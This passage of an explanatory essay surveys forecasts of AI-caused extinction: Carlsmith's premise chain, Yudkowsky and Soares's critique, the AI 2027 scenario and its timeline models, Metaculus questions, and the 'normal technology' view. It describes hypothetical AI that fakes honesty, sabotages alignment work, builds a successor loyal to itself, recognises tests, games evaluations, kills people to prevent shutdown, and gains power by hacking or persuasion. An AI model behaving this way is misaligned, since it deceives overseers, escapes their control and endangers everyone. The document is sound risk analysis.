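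The revision also breaks a rule of probability that he discusses in the same essay. A coherent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 5% therefore can't think they are more than 50% likely to ever reach 10%, because the average would then be above 5% even if every other possibility took them to zero. Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate soon after publishing it. He considers whether the evidence had changed that much, and allows that he may have been wrong the first time. So the higher figure mostly corrects an earlier mistake and is little evidence about anything AI did between 2021 and 2022.

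When Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to work on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, he wrote that he was still substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic.

### Whether long chains mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the tendency to underestimate the probability of a conclusion when the argument for it has many premises. People are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so each added premise lowers their estimate for the conclusion. Even if every premise is certain, someone who never goes above 90% will give a chain of six at most a 53% chance, and a chain of twelve at most 28%.

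People may also fail to fully assume the earlier premises when they estimate the later ones. If alignment turns out to be very hard, failures will probably also be more damaging and harder to correct. A forecaster who instead judges each premise by how likely it seems today will set the later probabilities too low.

A chain of premises can also leave out routes to the same outcome. For example, scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive to do so. In the discussion under the draft report, Carlsmith said he did not think such routes made up more than about half of the risk. If he is right, including them would at most roughly double his estimate.

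To check for bias, Carlsmith reworked the argument with only three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. He admits this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also notes that an argument with fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen.

Lifland objects that the premises lead people to picture one or a few AI systems and ask whether they would take over. But many organizations could build such systems, and he thinks humanity is safe only once it reaches a state in which no organization will deploy one that disempowers everybody. He compares this to a board game in which a good player looks for a winning position instead of just trying not to lose on the next turn. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state is important, but thought forecasting a good future in general would bring in too many other problems, such as human misuse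 of AI.

The opposite worry, that people accept each premise too easily, is equally serious. One forecaster in the draft report's discussion noted that breaking a question into steps is a standard way to correct overestimates. People tend to exaggerate the chance of dramatic events, and thinking through the steps that would have to come between, for example, a border clash and a war usually lowers their estimate. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about his own argument, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go". He also discusses it mostly with friends and colleagues who tend to be worried about AI already.

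The key terms can also change meaning from one premise to the next. Software that books a flight is planning in a weak sense, and readers can easily agree that companies will want more of it. The power-seeking argument depends on a much stronger sense of planning, strong enough to predict that an AI will seek power whenever power would help it. Carlsmith names this shift as one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead. A reader who accepts the incentives premise in the weak sense and the alignment premise in the strong sense cannot validly multiply their probabilities.

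The superforecasters' answers are a rough test of how much the format matters. Their overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their answers to the separate premises. Part of that gap may be a statistical artifact, since the product of a group's median answers is generally not the median of its members' products. But even 1% is only a fifth of Carlsmith's figure, so the length of the chain can't explain most of their disagreement with him.

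### Yudkowsky and Soares's reversal of the argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think Carlsmith's argument is backwards. Yudkowsky co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, every human will die. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the case published a month earlier, predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade.

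Their reasoning starts from how companies make AI. Developers grow a modern system through training rather than writing its goals into it, and it can end up with strange goals that happened to go along with good performance. Very few of the goals it might have would be best served by a world full of thriving humans. A superintelligence could overcome human resistance, and people would have no second attempt because the first failure would kill them.

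On this view, survival depends on a long chain of requirements. Someone has to find a way to give an AI the right goals, the method has to keep working on systems far more capable than any tested before, and every developer has to use it or be stopped. Suppose there are six such requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met if the earlier ones are. Humanity then survives with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%, and the chance of disaster is 74%. If disaster instead depended on six steps with the same probabilities, its chance would be about 26%.

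Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised the report as clear and well-reasoned but thought its 5% estimate was much too low. His own was above 77% by 2070. He doubted that governments and companies would respond competently to warnings, or that there would be many useful ones. A useful warning would have to come from an AI powerful enough to do great damage but weak enough for people to stop, and he thought that range was narrow.

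Logic alone doesn't show which of the two arrangements is right. Carlsmith's chain already allows six ways to avoid the catastrophe he describes, since it requires all six premises to be true. The dispute is over whether any one safety measure would be enough or all of them have to work. If three independent safeguards (say, training, monitoring and an international agreement) each have a 50% chance of working, the chance of disaster is 12.5% if any one is enough and 87.5% if all three are needed. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that all the safeguards are needed, and calling disaster "the default" doesn't show that.

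Their point that few possible goals are good for humans is also weaker than it looks, because it has the same flaw as the even split in the cube factory. Most printed pages are readable even though most possible arrangements of ink are gibberish, because nobody prints at random. The risk depends on which goals training tends to produce, and counting all possible goals doesn't help determine that.

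Carlsmith raises a different problem for people who are almost certain of disaster. Someone who puts the probability at 99.99% must think there is less than a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%. He recalls overhearing a worried researcher say that the researcher would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. That position is inconsistent, because if bad behavior by an AI would raise the probability of disaster, the absence of such behavior must lower it at least a little.

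A defender of the book could answer that an AI waiting for its chance would behave well until it was strong enough to win, so good behavior now is almost equally likely whether or not the book is right. Carlsmith also takes this possibility seriously. But it makes the book's theory hard to test before it is too late, and it means the theory's supporters should give less weight to alarming behavior in today's weak systems.

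The best technical reply is that mistakes need not happen all at once. Carlsmith thinks that weaker systems could steal money or seize infrastructure and be contained, and that recalls, new laws or even global bans could follow. He notes that nuclear accidents held back nuclear power in some countries and that people have largely refrained from human cloning. This reply assumes that takeoff is slow enough for people to learn from failures, and that the lessons still apply to the next generation of systems. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute both assumptions. Their objection to the second is harder to answer, because a safeguard that works on an AI too weak to take over has not been tested on one that could.

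### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for a loss of control (ability, inclination and opportunity). These roughly match Carlsmith's premises about timelines, alignment and deployment. The evidence on the three conditions is uneven.

The evidence is strongest on AI's abilities. Bengio and colleagues found that the length of programming task that AI agents could reliably complete had at least tripled in a year, and that developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centers. These findings support the premises about timelines and incentives. But even if both premises were certain and the others stayed the same, the product of Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities would rise only from 5% to about 10%, and the product of the superforecasters' from 0.2% to 0.3%.

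In practice the other premises would probably change too. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s instead of the 2060s, researchers have less time to solve alignment, and there are more years before 2070 in which something can go wrong. Still, the arithmetic helps explain a finding in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Progress in many AI capabilities, a popular topic in the debate, was not a strong source of disagreement between the participants who were worried about AI and those who were not.

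The question of inclination depends largely on whether good behavior in training carries over to new situations. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adapted Carlsmith's premises and added the precondition that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has since become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

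A model's ability to recognize tests undercuts one of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism, that testing would reveal many problems before release. If a model can recognize a test, passing it is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. This ability isn't evidence that the model wants power, however, since a model could notice that it is in a test and behave as it would anywhere else.

Developers now write long documents describing how their models should behave, and they can easily include a ban on world domination, which Carlsmith imagines as "rule number 1: seriously, do not take over the world". He has some sympathy with the view that most misalignment risk comes from AIs that disobey such documents, and relatively little from AIs that follow a badly written one. He joined Anthropic partly because he thinks even an obedient model could cause a catastrophe by following its instructions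 too literally.

There is less evidence about opportunity and correction. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures are voluntary, and none has yet had to stop a system that was seriously trying to escape control. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project might also disagree about what evidence to look for. The skeptics said they would learn most from the development of lethal technologies and from demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research.

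### From disempowerment to extinction

Carlsmith's last premise says that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. It does not say that anyone would die. A forecast of extinction needs a different last step:

P(extinction by this route) = P(disempowerment) × P(extinction | disempowerment)

Carlsmith's first five premises together imply a 5.4% chance of disempowerment. Carlsmith gives no figure for how likely an AI in control would be to let humanity die out. If it would do so in one case out of ten, the chance of extinction is about 0.5%, and if in nine out of ten, about 4.9%.

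Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute collected arguments about an AI's motives from teams of forecasters in a 2022 tournament. Some thought an AI might kill people to prevent them from shutting it down. This motive is strongest while the AI could still lose to humans. An AI that had already won would have less to fear from them, although it might worry that they would build a rival.

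Other forecasters expected humans to die as a side effect. An AI could use up resources that people need to live, or cool the planet to suit its machinery. Several AIs could fight one another for resources and kill the humans caught in between. These motives persist after a takeover and may grow stronger as the AI's projects expand.

Some of the arguments on the other side are weak because they leave out side effects. One is that AI would have no ill will, but people could still die as a side effect of what it does. Another is that hunting down people in remote places would take more effort than it was worth, but side effects that reach the whole planet could still kill them.

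A better argument is that space has far more resources than Earth, so an AI could leave humans alone and give up very little. But an AI that cared nothing for humans would have no reason to give up even that little. The argument becomes much stronger if training has given the AI even a slight concern for people. An AI with the resources of the solar system could keep humanity alive using a tiny fraction of what it owned, so humans could survive even if its goals were far from right.

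Carlsmith mentions partial alignment of this kind as one possible reason for optimism about a world run by AI. He doubts that sufficient intelligence would lead a being to discover what is right and act on it. If someone programs an AI to try to lose at chess, making it smarter won't make it try to win. He is also wary of relying on an AI to treat humans well for the sake of cooperation, because a system much more powerful than humans would have little to gain from cooperating with them.

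People and AI systems might also share power, for example because neither side could defeat the other without unacceptable losses. Carlsmith doubts that this arrangement would last if the AI had long-term goals and kept seeking more power.

His 2070 deadline applies only to humans' loss of power, so his 5% estimate would include a takeover in 2065 followed by human extinction a century later.

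## AI 2027: a dated scenario that ends in extinction

Carlsmith set one deadline, 2070, and left open most of what would happen before it. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2027*, a story that covers the years to 2030 in detail, much of it month by month. In one of its two endings, everyone is dead by mid-2030. The writers were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, the forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who rewrote the team's material to make it engaging. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

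The 2027 in the title is the single year in which the authors thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were somewhat later. A median can fall after the most likely year because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier.

### One vote, two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose Chinese rival, DeepCent, is a few months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. By August it has an AI that is also better than any human at choosing and interpreting experiments, and by December it has superintelligence. The early milestones describe particular jobs, so they avoid much of the dispute over whether AGI is a real threshold.

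OpenBrain trains its models mainly to succeed at hard tasks, and it can check their honesty only where answers are easy to verify. A model called Agent-4 therefore learns to look honest while its main goals are to advance its research and its own influence. In September 2027 the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment work. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

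In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain, and the successor makes itself indispensable to the government. It uses fear of China to get a huge robot industry built, while DeepCent's AI does the same in Beijing. The two AIs then make a deal, which people take for a peace agreement, and a single new AI replaces them both. For a while almost everyone lives in comfort. In mid-2030 the AI kills everyone because people are in the way of its expanding factories.

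In this scenario, the AI takes control first and kills people later, which is the order of events that the Existential Risk Observatory accused RAND of ignoring. The AI doesn't attack until it can do without human maintainers, and humans help build the robots that replace them. *AI 2027* puts the last plausible chance for people to keep control in December 2027, about two and a half years before they die.

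In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the model down. They replace it with systems that reason in plain English, so people can read what the systems are planning. Humanity survives, but a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials has authority over the most powerful AI in the world. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The second might also count as an existential catastrophe, depending on how the committee used its power.

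### From task lengths to a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains how the team estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive. One of its two methods starts from work by METR, a research organization that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024.

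A simple calculation from Nikola Jurkovic's estimates puts the arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2028. In March 2025 a leading model could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 250 hours, or a month and a half of work. That is 1,000 times as long, or about ten doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, that takes 45 months.

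Jurkovic and Lifland also gave a 40 to 45% chance that progress would accelerate, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In that case the time needed for n doublings, in months, is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

Ten doublings then take about 29 months, so the date moves up to August 2027. The full model adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems than they have released. It also accounts for AI speeding up research.

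Lifland thought the coder would need a horizon of ten years of work, 80 times as long as Jurkovic's estimate. The longer horizon delays the coder's arrival by more than two years if the horizon doubles at a steady rate, but by only about eight months if the doublings speed up.

After allowing for factors outside the models, Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a combined median of 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives some of their reasons, such as the difficulty of dividing a project among many AI agents and putting the pieces back together.

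### From a coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and forecast what happens next. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without help from AI or extra computing power, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

| Step | Time for humans alone | Speed-up at the start | Median date of arrival |
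|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 times | July 2027 |
| Superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 times | April 2028 |

A superhuman coder might make coding 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide which ones to try. The four years of work in the first step would take about ten months at that speed, and about two months at 25 times normal speed. The speed-up grows during the step, so the time needed falls between the two, and the simulation gives a median of just under four months. The median accounts for a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

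Each step is much harder than the last, so the fast takeoff depends on the speed-up growing faster than the difficulty. If the speed-up stayed fivefold, the 118 years of research would take almost 24 years instead of about one. Kokotajlo and Lifland are very unsure about all this, and their 80% range for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

These models forecast only what AI will be able to do. They give no probability that an AI like Agent-4 would turn against people, or that it would kill them if it did. The authors call their account of Agent-4's inner workings "our best-guess speculation".

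### titotal's critique and the reply

The main published criticism of the timeline model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but responded because the scenario kept spreading.

titotal's most serious complaint is about the accelerating curve. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the formula above can never give more than 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite by December 2028, when steady doubling would only just have reached 250 hours. This happens wherever the curve starts. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder. The 10% figure matters more than almost anything else in the model,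 yet the forecasters treated it as certain and gave little reason for choosing it.

AI 2027 argues that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubts this is true of language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits several mistakes. The most important was a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. In one example, the speed-up at the halfway point should have been 1.87, but the code would have made it 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast about nine months later. After all the corrections, including some from another critic, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder's arrival under the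 time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

The team kept the assumption of accelerating growth and concluded that it should have given more weight to it. An AI that was better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is a good argument that the curve must bend upwards at some point if such an AI is possible. It doesn't show whether the bend comes in 2028 or 2060, so the date still depends on a judgement like the 10%.

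titotal and Lifland also disagree about whether anyone should use such a shaky model. titotal recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI. Lifland replies that people can't avoid assuming something about when AGI will arrive. Someone who starts law school, for example, is betting that legal careers will last long enough to repay the cost. He is right, but a precise date can still make people more confident than the evidence justifies.

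In December 2025 the team replaced both models. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier models did, largely because the team assumed AI would speed up research less in the meantime.

### The forecasts of 2026

The forecasts soon began to shift back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

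By August the team preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, rather than time horizons (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their normal speed, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He thought the gain was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

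The starting speed-up is uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them four times as fast, while a METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 would delay Kokotajlo's date to the spring of 2030.

The team also compared its scenario with actual events and judged that AI was progressing 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Some predictions had failed. For example, in the scenario China's government brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 and gives them a huge share of the country's computing power, but the team saw no sign of this.

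The August update also clarified that the dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Governments could choose to slow it down. In July the group had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which a verified deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, who wrote the August update, treated its model's output differently. Kokotajlo largely accepted it, partly because time horizons, programmers' speed and AI companies' revenue all pointed to about the same date. Lifland moved his own dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in 2025, moving the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thought the later date looked more accurate. Halstead found the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 too confident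 and lowered it to 60%.

### Evidence from surveys and time horizons

METR's time horizons are easier to measure than programmers' speed. But nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much the growth in horizons will accelerate. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore gives more weight to programmers' speed.

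Some of the evidence on speed comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimate of how much AI speeds up their work rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. The gain over working without AI therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, more than three doublings. Part of the rise came from one unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, and after correcting for it the team put the doubling time at about three and a half months. The staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but that bias would have to be growing quickly to explain the whole rise.

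Time horizons give less support to the pace of the original story. *AI 2027* said that if growth kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people years. A time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 that doubled every 4.5 months would reach only about ten hours by then, and the accelerating curve from *Timelines Forecast* gives about 38 hours. Reaching tasks that take years by that date would require a much sharper acceleration, which AI might cause by helping with the research. The trend is also an unreliable basis for extrapolation, since *AI Futures Notes* describes it as noisy and pieced together from three different benchmarks.

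### Factories and institutions

Faster research inside AI companies need not change the rest of the world at the same speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for part of this gap in their other method of forecasting when the superhuman coder would arrive. Lifland estimated that AI would need about six months of progress at 2024's pace to go from handling coding projects with automatic tests to handling ones with only a vague description. Forecasters from FutureSearch estimated about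 18 months.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes two bottlenecks that skeptics expect. A shortage of computing power could slow AI research, and regulations and factory construction times could slow AI's effect on the economy. *AI 2027* disputes the first bottleneck, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

The second bottleneck hardly affects the part of the story set in 2027, when OpenBrain is using its own AI in its own data centers. It matters much more from 2028 on. By the end of that year, factories in the story are making a million robots a month, in an industry that could double in size in about a year even without outside help, while the world economy takes about 20 years to double. The authors point out that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, but it depends on mines, power stations and chip plants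 that it doesn't produce.

If the robot industry took 20 years to build instead of two, an AI would need human maintainers throughout, and people would have longer to discover its plans. Slow institutions could therefore delay extinction by decades even if superintelligence arrived on schedule. They would give less protection against an AI that took control early and was willing to wait.

### Checkpoints and vivid details

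Carlsmith's 5% estimate rests on six premises that readers can dispute, but it offers few events to watch for. *AI 2027* describes a mechanism and gives dates, so someone who doubts the ending can point to the step that seems wrong, such as Agent-4's training or the pace of robot building, and anyone can compare the scenario with events as they happen. Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario in August 2021. He got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

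These checks work best for the early part of the story. AI 2027 describes its forecasts through 2026 as much better grounded than the later ones, so a good record so far is evidence about the speed of progress but only weak evidence about whether a very capable AI would betray people. Even in 2029 there would be little sign of betrayal to observe, because in the race ending the AI behaves so well that most people think the alignment problem is solved. The signs of sabotage in September 2027 are a more useful checkpoint, since real companies could look for the same signs.

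Detail also makes a story less probable, because every added event has to happen too, just as every premise in Carlsmith's chain has to be true. Yet details tend to make a story more convincing, because they help people imagine how it could happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and another group the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although its version required an extra event. titotal suspects that *AI 2027* spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous.

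Events almost certainly won't follow *AI 2027* exactly, and *AI 2027* presents its scenario as one of many possible futures. But extinction doesn't depend on every detail. The AI could still kill everyone if China never stole OpenBrain's model, or if the committee voted by a different margin than in the story, such as 7–3. The probability of extinction is the sum over all the ways it could happen, and no one has written scenarios for most of them.

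## Metaculus's question on extinction within five years of AGI

*AI 2027* gives a date for human extinction but no probability. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and earn scores for accuracy, users estimate the probability of extinction within five years of AGI's arrival. Aldred (2024) posted the question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, on 22 July 2024. By the second half of 2026, 168 people had answered, and the combined forecast was 1%.

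The question is one of 33 in Metaculus' series *Five Years After AGI* (2024), which covers matters such as poverty, employment and economic growth. Unless they indicate otherwise, the questions assume that AGI has not caused extinction. In *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, Aldred, who then worked for Metaculus, put his own p(doom) at around 60%. He also advised readers to trust the crowd's forecasts on short-range geopolitical questions but to look at forecasters' reasoning before relying on their long-range answers.

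### The test that starts the clock

The five years begin when an AI system meets the conditions of an older Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the question that reproduces the conditions. A single system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it. It must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, given suitable robot hardware and written instructions. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

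The copy on Manifold requires a 90% average on the exam and at least 75% in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, includes only the first of these two requirements.

A system can qualify without a full public test if its developers credibly state that it could pass, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The system also has to be "unified", so that it could, for example, report on its progress while building the car. This requirement is meant to rule out four separate programs presented as one.

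Aldred's question closes on 1 January 2036, so if AGI arrives after 2030, the five years will run past the closing date. Metaculus warns that the resolution dates it lists are often approximate. Under its general rules, it annuls a conditional forecast if the condition turns out to be false, and nobody gets a score. Aldred's question covers extinction from any cause, so a natural pandemic that killed everyone three years after AGI would presumably count.

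### A median of 1% and a mean of 13%

In October 2024, when Metaculus had 70 forecasts on the question, their median was 1% and their mean was 13.2%. High forecasts raise the mean in proportion to their size, but the median is the middle forecast, so it doesn't depend on how far above it they are.

If the 70 people's forecasts had equal weight, a mean of 13.2% implies that they added up to 924 percentage points. The lower half, 35 people at 1% or less, contributed at most 35 of those points, so the other 35 people must have averaged at least 25%. A smaller group could also have given higher estimates. For example, 50 people at 1% and 20 people at 44% would produce almost exactly the same median and mean.

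Metaculus displays a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, partly because it is "fairly insensitive to outliers". That is sensible on most questions, where extreme forecasts are often careless, but here it makes a serious disagreement hard to see. If the 20 people at 44% all raised their forecasts to 99%, the median would still be 1%, while the mean would rise to 29%.

Someone who doesn't know which group is right should use something closer to the mean. If the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 25%, the overall risk is 13%. The median is a better choice for someone who thinks the high forecasts come mainly from careless or unrepresentative people. A commenter on *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* suspects that people interested in existential risk are more likely to answer such questions, which would push the mean up.

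Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that means are misleading when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Bates calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI but prefers to present the result as a better-than-even chance that the risk is below 3%. That fairly describes where most of the estimates lie, but a similar summary would also fairly describe the group of 50 and 20, whose mean is 13%. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention can't ignore the 20.

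The median was 7% when *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* compared AI forecasts, apparently in early 2025. By October 2025 it was 2%, with 142 forecasters, and it then returned to 1%. These changes are weak evidence that the danger changed, because a few new forecasters can shift the median a long way when nearly half the group is close to 1% and nearly half is far above it. Linch, a forecaster quoted in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, thought that a single comment had arguably changed the community's estimates on such questions by about 10%.

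### Why forecasters start from AGI

Narrow AI seems an unlikely cause of extinction because it lacks breadth and agency. A protein model might help someone design a pathogen, but it can't make a plan, recruit helpers or keep power stations running after humans are gone. RAND's team thought an AI would need several such abilities at once. AGI would be the first kind of AI to have them together, so it is the first that could plausibly cause extinction by itself.

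AGI is a better starting point for a forecast than superintelligence, although superintelligence is closer to the danger that most worried people have in mind. AGI comes earlier, and observers can check whether a machine has passed a test such as building a model car. It is hard to write a test for superintelligence because it would have to measure abilities that no human has, and people could already have lost control by the time they agreed that a system had passed.

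Because the five-year period starts when AGI arrives, someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can also compare their views of the danger directly.

A harmless system might pass Metaculus's test for AGI. Ånestrand (2025) warns in *Forecasting AGI* that a system could meet all of Metaculus's conditions and still be unable to act independently enough to replace human workers. A company could also train one system on exactly the four tasks in the test, and the requirement that it be "unified" would not obviously exclude it. Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that it is at 76%. If a harmless system passed, the five-year period would start and might end before anyone had built a dangerous one. A low forecast of extinction would then reflect the weak test and be little evidence that AGI is safe.

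The test could also err in the opposite direction, by failing an AI that was better than any human at research, persuasion and hacking but clumsy with small plastic parts. Metaculus users' other forecasts suggest that superintelligence might arrive before any AI passes the test, which would make passing it useless as an early warning. In 2026 their median date for a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass an easier test with no robotics, was September 2027. They expected superintelligence about 28 months after that, around January 2030, and an AI that passes the harder test in November 2030. This comparison is rough because it adds medians from different questions, which different people answered.

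Superintelligence could also take much longer to arrive. The middle half of the forecasts behind the 28-month figure ranged from about eight months to almost ten years. If the danger begins only after a takeoff near the slow end of that range, most of it falls outside the question's five-year window.

A different definition might reduce these errors. METR's *AGI* quotes a 1997 definition from work on international security, which required AI usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. This is much closer to what an attempt at extinction would involve, but would be harder to test than an exam score. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner (2026) recommends that people who expect a sudden change name the exact milestone they think will trigger it and explain why. One of her examples is fully automated AI research, which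 could cause rapid self-improvement.

### AI as normal technology

Some critics reject the search for a better threshold altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. They think AI may well transform society, as electricity did, but expect people to stay in control while it happens.

The argument separates three stages, in which researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organizations learn to use the products and change how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides on the paper, Narayanan illustrates the stages with language models, the code editors companies build on them, and the simple apps early users then make. Progress at the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the last one much. Electricity took decades to spread through the economy,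 and annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first bomb had clearly worked, and its effects were immediate. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and its effects to take longer. Tests based on exam scores encourage companies to build systems that do well on exams. Definitions based on economic impact describe the state of the world, which depends on what people allow AI to do. For instance, however clever an AI is, it can't replace a medical researcher if society refuses to let it run large experiments on patients.

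Kapoor and Narayanan base their argument about extinction on a distinction between capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it receives, and power, which is its ability to change the world. People decide how much power a system gets by controlling its access to money, machines and networks. They think companies have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, as with self-driving cars, and that governments can add to those reasons. On this view, humans can remain in control however capable AI becomes.

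The argument about slow adoption is stronger for the economy than for extinction, because an AI that escaped from its developer's data center would not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganize. The distinction between capability and power is more relevant, since every route to extinction that RAND's team studied requires physical power. But a capable enough system can also gain power that nobody meant to grant, by hacking into machines it has no permission to use or by persuading people to give it permission.

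People may also hand over power willingly. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. The post objects that such AI hardly sounds normal. A more serious problem is that an executive who always follows the AI's advice keeps formal control but provides little of the oversight that Kapoor and Narayanan rely on.

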